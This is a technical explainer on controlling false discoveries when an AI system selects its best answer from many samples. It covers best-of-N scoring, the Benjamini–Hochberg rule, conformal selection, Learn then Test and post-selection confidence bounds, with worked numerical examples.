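# Controlling false discoveries when an AI system picks its best answer from many

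## How picking the best of many answers produces false discoveries

A language model builds its answers by random sampling, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Developers can therefore have the system write many answers, score each one and show the user only the highest scorer, which on average gives the user a better answer. But the more candidates a search covers, the more chances a bad one has to score well by luck or through a flaw in the scoring. Researchers in medicine and genomics ran into the same statistical problem long ago. A false discovery is an answer that the system returns or accepts although it falls short of the stated quality standard.

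Statisticians have worked since the 1950s to limit false discoveries when people search through many possibilities. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether their methods can certify what an AI system picks: theorems, which hold under stated assumptions; measurements of whether model outputs meet those assumptions; experiments that count the wrong answers among the accepted ones; and field records from AI systems that have searched very large pools of candidates.

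### Best-of-N and the gap between score and quality

The simplest version of the method is called best-of-N. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines it as drawing N responses to a prompt independently from the model, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. Each response is called a candidate. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons between pairs of answers, but *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) also lists majority votes, verifiers and other judges. For computer programs, the score can be the number of tests a candidate passes.

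A score is only a stand-in for quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the learned score and the true usefulness of an answer as two different functions with an error between them. In the simplest notation:

score = true quality + error

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because its quality is high or because its score contains a large positive error, and a larger pool tends to contain more extreme values of both. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that repeated sampling makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer but doesn't ensure that the selector picks it.

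Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt would not change those comparisons. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable across prompts. A good answer to one question and a poor answer to another might both score 2. Best-of-N also returns an answer even when all N candidates are bad.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how often picking the best of N answers led to accepting a bad one. They tuned a 270-million-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a separate sentiment classifier as a stand-in for the truth. They trained their reward model on simulated choices that included the option of rejecting every answer, so a score above zero should mean that an answer is acceptable. Over 1,000 test prompts, the number of selected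 answers that the reward model rated acceptable but the classifier rated unacceptable rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Mean quality also rose, because on most prompts extra draws turn up something better. On hard prompts, where the model almost never writes an acceptable answer, extra draws mostly give bad answers more chances to score above zero. This is a toy task with a very small model, so the size of the increase probably doesn't carry over to other systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small.

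### A base-rate example

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good. A verifier passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. On average, 9.5 of the good candidates and 49.5 of the 990 bad ones pass, so about 84% of the candidates that pass are bad.

The verifier errs on only one candidate in twenty, whether good or bad, but most of the candidates it passes are bad because only 10 of the 1,000 are good. If 100 were good, 32% of those that pass would be bad, and if 500 were good, 5% would be. With only 10 good candidates, reducing the bad share of those that pass to 10%, while still passing 95% of the good ones, would require a verifier that passes only about one bad candidate in a thousand. A pass-or-fail verifier also doesn't rank the 59 candidates that pass, so a system that returns one of them at random returns a bad answer 84% of the time.

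The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers a test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. In a population where 1% have the condition, 86% of the positive results are false. He called that figure a false discovery rate. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that the name might have been a mistake, since statisticians already used it when testing many hypotheses at once. For an AI system, computing this kind of rate requires knowing the share of good candidates in the pool, which the operator usually doesn't know. The methods for testing many hypotheses can work without it.

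### p-values, familywise error and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default claim that the evidence might overturn. For a candidate answer the natural null hypothesis is "this answer is bad", and rejecting it means accepting the answer. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here that is the chance that a bad answer would score at least as high as this one did. (Ranking the score among those of answers with known quality gives a conformal p-value, which needs no model of the data.)

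Every candidate that passes the verifier in the example has a p-value of 0.05, but 84% of them are bad, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that an answer has a 5% chance of being bad.

The chance of a false discovery grows with the number of candidates tested. If m candidates are all bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^m, which is above 64% for twenty tests and above 99% for a hundred (Sargsyan, 2025, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*). The probability of at least one false rejection is called the familywise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level α by requiring a p-value of at most α/m from each candidate. For 1,000 candidates and α = 0.05, that threshold is 0.00005, which many good candidates will miss.

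Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a milder target. Let R be the number of rejections, which here means accepted answers, and V the number of bad ones among them. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when nothing is accepted. Their rule for keeping it below α has three steps:

- Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and write p(k) for the k-th.
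- Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kα/m.
- Accept the k candidates with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

If every candidate with a p-value of at most t is accepted, an average of at most mt bad ones will be accepted. If k candidates qualify, mt/k is therefore a cautious estimate of the bad share, and the rule uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below α. In the example above, t = 0.05 accepts 59 of the 1,000 candidates, so the estimate is 50/59, or 85%, which is far too high for α = 0.1. The rule would accept ten candidates at that α if all ten had p-values of at most 0.001. This is the same one-in-a-thousand standard as before, but the rule reaches it without requiring anyone to know how many candidates are good.

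Benjamini and Hochberg tried their rule for controlling the false discovery rate on a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level requires p-values of at most 0.0033 and keeps three findings. Their rule keeps a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095, because its threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013. Their proof assumes independent test statistics, which is a substantial assumption when all the answers come from one model.

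The FDR is an average over repetitions, so any single batch can have a higher share of errors. Batches where nothing is accepted count as zero, so a procedure that accepts answers in only one batch out of ten, and is wrong about all of them, has an FDR of 10%. Its selective error, the probability that an answer is wrong given that it was accepted, is 100%. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that they did not target the error share among non-empty batches because that share is 1 when every null hypothesis is true, whatever the procedure does.

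Searches run by language models have high FDRs when nobody corrects for the number of hypotheses. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had models search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to write overlong summaries, and then checked the reported patterns on fresh outputs. Uncorrected searches had FDRs between roughly 0.4 and 0.95. A variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule brought the FDRs close to the target of 0.1 but yielded 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the FDR was 41% without correction and near 1% with a sequential correction whose target was 5%, which suggests that the correction was stricter than necessary.

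### Calibration sets and exchangeability

Computing a p-value for an answer requires knowing something about what scores bad answers tend to get. Developers usually learn this from a calibration set, a group of examples with known quality labels that they hold back to set the acceptance rule. The theorems assume that these examples resemble the new ones.

Examples are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if they all come from the same source and none affects another, like repeated rolls of one die. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the calibration and new examples does not change their joint probabilities. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing an ace makes the next card slightly less likely to be an ace.

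Best-of-N can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose developers calibrate on single answers and choose a pass mark that rejects 95% of the bad ones. If the system then draws 32 candidates for a prompt and all are bad, the probability that all 32 score below the mark is 0.95^32, or 19%. In the other 81% of cases, the system accepts a bad answer. Rho and Lee used the same formula to raise their pass mark from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32. With that adjustment and sampling in two rounds of 16, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while mean quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466.

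### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject certify three different things, often in similar language.

When a system handles many prompts and accepts only some of its answers, a bound on the FDR limits the expected share of bad answers among those it accepts. It does not limit the chance that any particular accepted answer is bad. Suppose a system accepts ten answers a day, exactly one of them is bad, and the bad one always has the top score. The FDR is 10%, but anyone who acts only on the top-scoring answer is wrong every day. Benjamini and Hochberg named the choice of a single treatment from several competitors as a case where familywise control still matters.

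Ordinary error bars don't give a valid bound on the true quality of a selected winner, because they assume the item was chosen before anyone saw the data. Colquhoun simulated trials with a true effect of 1, and those that reached significance showed an average effect of 1.14, an instance of the winner's curse. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) studied the selection of recipes, which are combinations of prompt, number of samples and scoring rule. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, error bars for the best-looking recipe were too optimistic in up to 22.5% of random data splits, compared with a nominal 5%. The paper's corrected bound never failed in those tests, but it was loose. On the full test split, it certified an error rate of at most 10.9%, while the held-out error was 3.9%.

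Many systems sample a model repeatedly and return the most common answer. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) give a test that certifies an answer as the model's single most probable one, which they describe as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time, and a certificate that the wrong answer is the most probable one would be valid. Li and Long prove more generally that voting improves rapidly with more samples when the correct answer is the model's most probable one, and that more samples can amplify the error when it isn't. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports correlations between agreement and correctness in twelve combinations of model and benchmark. All were positive but none exceeded 0.6, so a rule that accepts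 every high-agreement answer still accepts many wrong ones.

### Noise and systematic error in the score

The error term in the score has two parts, which respond very differently to repeated measurement. The first, random noise, changes from one measurement to the next. A judge model may give the same essay a 7 on one run and an 8 on another, or an unreliable program may happen to pass its few test runs. Averaging sixteen independent measurements cuts the typical size of this noise to a quarter. If an answer won because of noise, the remedy is to measure it again and ignore the score that got it selected.

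Averaging repeated scores of the same answer does not remove systematic error. If a reward model gives extra credit for length, it gives a padded answer the same extra credit every time, so the average is too high. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated outputs among the typical results of optimising against a flawed reward model. They warn that sampling more answers (a larger N) can make this worse, a problem called score over-optimisation, because it raises the chance of finding answers that exploit the flaws. Averaging several reward models makes the choice less sensitive to the errors of any one model, but it cannot remove an error that they all share.

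Corrections for multiple testing don't remove it either. Sargsyan describes an AI system whose code saw the validation data during training. Its p-values come out too small, and no FDR procedure can repair them. True labels can help. If the scorer overrates padded answers, bad padded answers in the calibration set will score high too, and the pass mark will rise to match. This works only if such answers are about as common in the calibration set as in the pool from which the system accepts. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation pushes towards outputs that were rare or absent when people collected the data, and the calibration labels give little or no protection against errors in those outputs.

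## Theorems on batches: controlling the share of bad answers among those accepted

A hospital that drafts X-ray reports with an AI model might have more drafts each day than its radiologists can check. It could release some of them unchecked if it knew that only a small share of those were bad. Conformal selection bounds the false discovery rate (FDR), which is an average over calibration sets and batches. Exact binomial thresholds and Learn then Test instead bound the selective error, for all but a small share of the calibration sets that developers might have drawn.

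### Conformal selection step by step

Even if every answer has a calibrated confidence, releasing only the confident ones can let through a large share of bad answers. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tested the equivalent in a search for molecules that act against HIV, using data in which only about 3% do. They used conformal prediction, a standard calibration method that gives each molecule a set of possible labels containing the true label with a chosen probability. At 90%, the sets contained the true label for about 90% of all molecules. But among the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", about 80% were inactive, and even at 99% the share was above 35%. At the 90% level, the method allows errors on 10% of all molecules, and many of those errors can fall among the few molecules that a chemist would pick.

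Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès propose instead, calibrates the act of selecting. The null hypothesis for each new answer is "this answer is not good enough", meaning that its unknown quality is at or below a level that the user has set. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the target α and a score, without using the calibration answers or the new ones.
2. Score the n calibration answers, whose quality the developers know, and the m new answers.
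3. For each new answer, compute the conformal p-value: p = (1 + number of bad calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1).
4. Run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule on the m p-values and accept the answers it selects.

If the calibration answers and the new answers are exchangeable, the FDR is at most α. This holds for any score and any number of calibration answers, though a poor score makes the method accept fewer answers. On the HIV data with α = 0.1, the average error share was 0.096. Because the score was weak, the method selected only about 26 of roughly 8,000 molecules and found 8% of the active ones.

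An ordinary p-value of 0.05 means that 5% of bad answers would score this high. With conformal p-values, an answer instead has at most a 5% chance of being both bad and given a p-value of 0.05 or less. If half of all answers are bad, up to 10% of the bad ones can have p-values that low, and Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% do. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule can work with this weaker property because accepting every answer with p ≤ t from a batch of m still lets through at most mt bad answers on average.

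### A worked example

With 199 calibration answers, 10 new answers and α = 0.2, the divisor in the p-value is 200, and the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.2/10, or 0.02k.

| New answer, by score | Bad calibration answers scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
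| 5 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.120 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 39 | 0.200 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 79 | 0.400 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 119 | 0.600 | 0.20 |

The sixth answer is the last whose p-value is within its limit, so the rule accepts six answers. With just one more bad calibration answer above it, the sixth answer's p-value would be 0.125 and the rule would accept five.

With six answers accepted, the rule's estimate of the share of bad answers is 10 × 0.12/6, or 20%. Accepting the seventh answer as well would raise the estimate to 2/7, or 29%.

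### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

If we knew whether a new answer was good, we could rank it with the 199 calibration answers, placing the bad answers first, from highest score to lowest, and all the good answers after them. Because the answers are exchangeable, the new answer would be equally likely to occupy any of the 200 places, so it would have a 4/200, or 2%, chance of being among the first four.

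If the new answer is bad, its place in the line is one plus the number of bad calibration answers that outscore it, which is 200 times its p-value. The chance that it is bad and has a p-value of at most 0.02 is therefore at most 2%. If it is good, its p-value no longer matches its place in the line, but accepting a good answer is not an error. So the method can treat every new answer as if it were bad when computing its p-value.

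When the rule accepts R of the m answers in a batch, the largest p-value it can accept is αR/m, and each bad answer it accepts adds 1/R to the bad share. If R were fixed, a given answer would be bad and accepted with probability at most αR/m. Each answer would then add at most α/m to the FDR, so the FDR for all m answers would be at most α. In the example, each of the ten answers could add at most 0.02.

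R is not fixed, though, because it depends on the same calibration answers as the p-values do. For any bad answer that the rule accepts, Jin and Candès change the p-values within the proof, without changing the accepted set. They set the bad answer's p-value to zero and recalculate the others so that they depend only on the pooled collection of 200 answers, not on which of them is new. Given the pooled collection, R is then a fixed number, while the new answer is still equally likely to be any member of the collection, so the fixed-R argument applies.

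Formally, each new answer must be exchangeable with the calibration answers, given the other new answers. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, and so does a calibration set drawn at random from a finite pool. The condition fails if the new prompts are harder than the calibration prompts. Jin and Candès give the example of a company that calibrates on last year's job applicants, who may have been more competent than this year's. The condition also generally fails if several candidates in the batch come from one prompt.

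### Conformal Alignment

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied conformal selection to the outputs of language and vision-language models. The method needs a set of prompts with trusted reference answers. The model answers each prompt, and an automatic check compares its answer with the reference. For trivia questions, an answer counted as good if it scored at least 0.3 on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference. For chest X-rays, a labelling program checked the model's report and the radiologist's for 14 possible findings, and the model's report counted as good if the two matched on at least 12.

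The method randomly splits these labelled examples into two parts. It uses the first to train a small predictor, such as a logistic regression, to estimate whether an answer is good. The predictor's inputs include the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true and several measures of how far repeated answers to the same prompt agree. The predictor then scores the new answers and those in the second part, the calibration set, and the rest of the method follows conformal selection. In tests on question answering and X-ray reports, the FDR stayed at or below its target.

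Gui and colleagues drew 20 answers to each trivia question, but they certified only the first and used the full set only to compute the agreement measures. Each prompt therefore contributed one answer to the calibration set or to the batch, as the theorem requires. A best-of-N system can meet the same condition if developers calibrate on the answers it selects, drawn and selected in the same way as the new ones.

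The guarantee applies to bad answers as the check defines them. Gui and colleagues point out that the X-ray labelling program can disagree with human evaluators, so a batch with an FDR of 5% by the program's labels could have a higher FDR by a radiologist's. They suggest using human labels, which requires no change to the method.

The method accepts more answers when the model is right more often and when the predictor is better at separating good answers from bad ones. If the model's overall error rate is below α, the method can accept nearly all of them.

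### Dividing by all calibration answers or only by the bad ones

Papers on conformal selection compute the p-value in two ways. Both use the same count of high-scoring bad answers, but one divides it by the number of all calibration answers plus one, and the other divides it by the number of bad calibration answers plus one. Conformal Alignment and the main method of Jin and Candès use the first version. Jin and Candès also analyse the second version, which matches earlier methods for classification and outlier detection.

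The larger divisor gives smaller p-values, so with it the rule accepts every answer it would accept with the smaller divisor, and sometimes more. In the worked example, at least 119 of the calibration answers are bad. If exactly 119 are bad, the smaller divisor is 120, and the sixth answer's p-value becomes 24/120, or 0.2, which is above its limit of 0.12. The rule then accepts five answers instead of six.

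The gap widens as the model gets better. Dividing by only the bad answers at target α gives the same result as dividing by all the answers at a target of α × (bad + 1)/(all + 1). With 199 answers, a 20% target therefore works like 12% if 119 are bad, and like 2% if only 19 are. On the HIV data, where about 97% of molecules were inactive, the choice hardly mattered, and the two versions selected an average of 26.5 and 24.8 molecules at α = 0.1. On a small recruitment data set, where good applicants were much more common, Jin and Candès found that dividing by only the bad answers had much lower power, meaning it found a much smaller share of the good applicants.

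The smaller divisor accepts fewer answers but gives a stronger guarantee. Its FDR bound holds for any mix of good and bad answers in the new batch, whereas the larger divisor's bound requires bad answers to be as common in the batch as in the calibration set. If a change in the user base made bad answers twice as common but left the distribution of their scores unchanged, the FDR with the larger divisor could reach about twice its target, while the smaller divisor's bound would still hold. An operator who expects the error rate to drift therefore has a reason to use the smaller divisor.

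### Pass marks that hold for most calibration sets

Conformal selection computes a new cutoff for every batch. Many developers would rather set one cutoff and use it for months, and they care about the selective error at that cutoff.

The selective error is easy to test when the mark is fixed in advance and the examples are independent. The number of wrong answers among the calibration answers that clear the mark then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. In the example, suppose the mark lies just below the fifth new answer's score, and 80 calibration answers clear it, 9 of them wrong. The observed error is 11%. If the true selective error were 20%, the probability of 9 or fewer wrong answers would be 2.9%, which is a p-value for the null hypothesis that the selective error at this mark is above 20%.

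Running the calculation in reverse gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the highest error rate at which the probability of 9 or fewer wrong answers is still at least δ, the risk of a false certificate that the developers will tolerate. For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 17%. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

Developers rarely know the right pass mark in advance, and if they try a hundred and keep the most lenient one that passes the test, they are again testing many hypotheses without a correction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each setting of a system as a hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis for each pass mark on a list is that the error at that mark is above α. The method computes a p-value for each mark from the calibration data, applies a correction that keeps the familywise error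 rate at or below δ, and certifies the marks whose null hypotheses are rejected, if any. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified mark meets the target, so developers can pick any of them, even after looking at the data.

With the Bonferroni correction, each mark in a list of 100 would need a p-value of at most 0.001 to pass when δ = 0.1. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. It starts at the strictest mark, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first mark in the sequence whose true error is above α. The chance of passing that mark is at most δ, so the chance of a false certificate is also at most δ, however long the list is.

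In the example, suppose all the stricter marks have passed. The mark at the fifth answer also passes, since 2.9% is below 10%. Now suppose 100 calibration answers clear the next mark, at the sixth answer, and 23 of them are wrong. The observed error of 23% is already above 20%, so the procedure stops and releases five of the new answers. Conformal selection released six because its estimate uses the share of new answers that cleared that mark, which was 60%, compared with 50% of the calibration answers.

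The order of the tests can't depend on the calibration data, and a poor order can end the procedure before it certifies anything. If the strictest mark is tested first and only five calibration answers clear it, the mark fails even when all five are correct, because that would happen 33% of the time (0.8^5) at a true error rate of 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the version with one starting point to lengthen lists of recommended items until a test fails. There the FDR is the expected share of bad items in a list, and the chance that it exceeds α is below δ.

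Selective error needs more care than most of the error measures that Learn then Test handles, because it is a ratio of two unknown quantities. The share of all prompts that end in an accepted wrong answer is a simple average, but it can be low when selective error is high. For example, a system that accepts 5% of its answers and gets all of those wrong scores only 5%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) uses a different average. In the simplest case, an accepted wrong answer counts as 1 − α, an accepted right answer as −α and a rejected answer as zero. The expected value is at or below zero exactly when the selective error is at most α.

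Besides bounding selective error, the certificate puts lower bounds on the acceptance rate and on a measure of usefulness that subtracts a penalty for each refusal. These matter because a system can achieve low selective error by answering almost nothing. All three bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the developers choose the thresholds after seeing the calibration data. If no pair of thresholds qualifies, the procedure reports that the request is infeasible.

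### An average over calibration sets compared with a bound for most of them

Suppose that half of all possible calibration sets lead to a cutoff with a 10% error share in large batches, and the other half lead to 30%. The average is 20%, so a method with this behaviour satisfies an FDR bound of 0.2. But the team draws only one calibration set. If that set leads to the 30% cutoff, 30% of the accepted answers will be wrong for as long as the team uses it. Learn then Test with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 would rule out this behaviour, because at most one calibration set in ten may lead to a cutoff whose true error is above 20%, though it doesn't limit how far above 20% the error can be for those sets.

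Neither bound limits the share of bad answers in any particular batch. Under an FDR bound of 20%, half or more of the accepted answers can be bad in up to two batches out of five. The high-probability bound accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample but not in the batch, so even with a pass mark certified at 20% selective error, three of six accepted answers can be wrong.

For a fixed pass mark and independent new answers, the FDR equals the selective error multiplied by the probability that the batch contains at least one accepted answer. A bound on the selective error at a mark therefore also bounds the FDR at that mark, but an FDR bound may not bound the selective error when many batches contain no accepted answers. In large batches, the probability of at least one accepted answer is usually close to one, so the two measures nearly agree.

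The high-probability bound lets through fewer answers than FDR control, because the observed error on the calibration set has to be some way below α before a threshold can pass. If a team recalibrates often on fresh data, its share of bad accepted answers will average out close to the FDR, so it may prefer to control the FDR and accept more answers. A team has more reason to choose the high-probability bound if it calibrates once and then leaves the system running.

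### Relaxing the fixed plan

Plain conformal selection requires developers to choose the score, the criterion and the target before they look at the calibration answers or the new ones. Several extensions each relax one of these requirements but still assume exchangeability.

A team with five candidate scores might run conformal selection with each and keep the one that accepts the most answers. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, report that this greedy approach pushed the FDR well above its target in their experiments. The choice uses the quality labels of the calibration answers but not those of the new ones, so the two groups are no longer interchangeable. Their method, OptCS, chooses a score separately for each new answer. It adds that answer to the calibration set, labels it as bad, and picks the score by a procedure whose result doesn't depend on the order of the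 answers in the enlarged set. If the new answer really is bad, its label is correct and the symmetry argument still holds. An extra pruning step handles the more complicated dependence among the p-values. Other versions of OptCS train the score on all the labelled data, so developers don't have to split a small set in two.

OptCS still requires the analyst to fix the selection procedure in advance. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the analyst change it partway through. It first recasts conformal selection as a screening process. The calibration answers and new answers are ranked together, and the analyst removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, the method estimates the share of bad answers among the remaining new ones, using the same formula that gave 1.2/6 in the worked example. When the estimate falls to α or below, the method accepts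 all the remaining new answers.

In adaptive conformal selection (ACS), the analyst can use the labels of the removed answers to retrain the score and reorder the rest of the line. The analyst can also start favouring variety among the accepted items, or add labels that experts have since given to rejected answers. The FDR bound still holds because the method controls what the analyst can see at each step and hides the labels of the calibration answers still in the line.

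An answer may also have to meet several criteria. Suppose one selection accepts ten answers as accurate and another accepts ten as safe, each with one mistake. If only two answers appear on both lists, those two could be the mistakes, and every answer that passed both selections would be bad. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies numerical outcomes that must fall inside a range, or in any one of several ranges. For a single range, its method builds one score that treats every value outside the range as a failure. For several ranges, it pools all the p-values into one run of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. In one simulation with a target of 0.3, the method had a bad share of 0.29, while simple baselines had 0.38 and 0.20. When the labels are simply pass or fail, developers can get the same protection by labelling an answer "good" only if it meets every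 criterion and then using ordinary conformal selection.

Users often don't know what error level they can tolerate until they see how many answers it would give them, but choosing α after seeing the results invalidates the usual bound. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, replace p-values with e-values, where larger values mean stronger evidence that an answer is good. With m new answers, the e-value form of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule accepts k of them at level α if each has an e-value of at least m/(kα). Each k therefore has a smallest level at which it would pass, and that level can serve as an estimate of the share of bad answers among those k. With ten new answers, accepting five whose e-values are all at least 10 gives an estimate of 10/(5 × 10), or 20%. The user can see the estimate for every k before choosing one.

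This method guarantees that the true share of bad answers among those accepted, divided by the estimated share, averages at most one. Zhu and Simeone describe the average estimate as an approximate upper bound on the FDR, but the approximation can be poor when the estimate varies a lot. Suppose half of all batches contain no bad answers and have an estimate of 10%, while in the other half every accepted answer is bad and the estimate is 50%. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages exactly one. But the FDR is 50%, while the average estimate is 30%.

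A more basic difficulty with free-text answers is that two correct answers can use different words. Selective generation with entailment labels defines correctness by whether one text follows logically from another, and bounds the FDR under that definition. The supervised version needs human annotators to label the examples. A semi-supervised version needs fewer human labels because it also uses unlabelled examples, which it labels using a function learned through conformal prediction.

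### What the guarantees leave open about a single answer

None of these methods guarantees anything about one particular answer. In the worked example, 80 calibration answers scored at least as high as the fifth new answer, and 9 of them were wrong. 100 scored at least as high as the sixth, and 23 of them were wrong. So 20 calibration answers scored between the two, and 14 of those were wrong. An answer that scores about as high as the sixth is therefore wrong roughly 70% of the time, yet conformal selection accepts it at a target of 20%.

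This is consistent with the theorem. Jin and Candès show that, with a constant quality threshold, the FDR is in effect the average of the accepted answers' individual probabilities of being bad. Five answers with a 10% chance of being bad and one with a 70% chance average exactly 20%. The sixth answer's p-value of 0.12 doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is based on all the bad answers with that score or higher, not just those with scores close to it.

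The errors can also cluster in one type of prompt, such as legal questions. Running the selection separately for each type bounds the FDR within each, but every type then needs its own calibration answers.

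## Theorems on the winner: confidence bounds for the answer that was picked

A best-of-N system returns one candidate, and its user wants to know how good that candidate is. The developer can compute confidence bounds on its quality if they have a noisy but unbiased measurement of each candidate's quality. The same theorems apply whether the candidates are answers, prompts or whole models. Prompts are the easiest example because a developer can try each one on many questions.

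Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts for the same task and tests each on a separate set of 100 questions with known answers. A prompt's true quality is its accuracy over all questions of that kind. If that accuracy is about 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose all 100 prompts have a true accuracy of exactly 0.5, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the best measured accuracy averages 0.625. The excess of 0.125 is the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 0.077 for 10 prompts to 0.162 for 1,000.

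An ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors, or 0.082, from the measured accuracy. For the winner, this bound averages 0.543, which is above its true accuracy. The bound fails if any of the 100 measurements is more than 0.082 too high, which happens 99.4% of the time.

The problem shrinks when one candidate is better than the rest, because it then wins without much luck. In simulations from *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), ordinary 90% intervals for the winner contained the true value in under 1% of data sets when no candidate was better than the others, in 78% when the differences were moderate, and in 89% when they were large.

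### A bound for every candidate at once

The Bonferroni correction gives each of the 100 prompts a lower bound with an error probability of 0.05%, so the probability that all 100 bounds hold is at least 95%. If they all hold, the winner's bound holds, whichever prompt wins. Each bound subtracts 3.29 standard errors, or 0.165, twice the uncorrected amount. In the example, the winner's corrected bound averages 0.46, a little below the true accuracy of 0.5.

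Bonferroni allows the errors to depend on one another in any way. This matters because developers usually test all their prompts on the same questions, so an unusually easy set of questions raises every measured accuracy together. A developer who knows how the errors correlate can instead calculate the distribution of the largest error and subtract its 95th percentile, a method that *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes as a projection interval. This margin is barely smaller than Bonferroni's when the errors are independent (3.28 standard errors instead of 3.29), but it can be much smaller when they are positively correlated.

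Developers often don't know in advance how many prompts they will try. Tavory and Cohen (2026), in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, handle this by giving each position in the search a fixed share of the total error probability, with shares that sum to at most one. For example, the t-th prompt could get 1/(t(t+1)) of the 5%. The bound for the hundredth prompt would then subtract 0.22 instead of 0.165, but the developer could stop the search at any point. The bound still requires an unbiased measurement of each new prompt. A developer doesn't get one by studying the mistakes on the test questions, writing a better prompt and testing it on the same questions.

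### Conditioning on which candidate won

Bonferroni's guarantee holds on average over all the candidates that might have won, so the intervals can be less reliable for some winners than for others. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate's true value was four standard errors above all the others. The 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, and almost always when the best candidate won. When the choice was a mistake and a different candidate won, they contained it only 81% of the time.

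Conditional inference requires the stated coverage for each candidate separately, given that it won. If the errors are normal, then given the runner-up's value, the winner's measurement follows a normal distribution with everything below that value cut off, because the winner must have measured higher. The confidence interval consists of the true values under which the observed measurement would not be extreme for this truncated distribution. Statisticians call this the polyhedral method, because conditions such as "candidate 7 beat all the others" define a polyhedron in the space of possible measurements.

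If the winner is far ahead, the truncation removes almost nothing and the interval is close to the ordinary one. If the winner is barely ahead, the measurement lies right at the cut-off, and very low true values could explain it about as well as high ones. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives an approximation for the 95% lower bound: it falls below the runner-up's value by roughly three times the squared standard error divided by the lead. With a standard error of 0.05 and a lead of 0.005, the bound is roughly 1.5 below the runner-up's value, which is useless for an accuracy between 0 and 1.

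Halving a small lead roughly doubles the length of the interval, and very small leads are common enough to make the average length infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that polyhedral intervals in regression can have infinite expected length. They also note that such an interval can still be short most of the time. For the 100 equally good prompts, it would rarely be short, because the winner leads by only 0.018 on average, and at that lead the conditional bound subtracts about 0.42.

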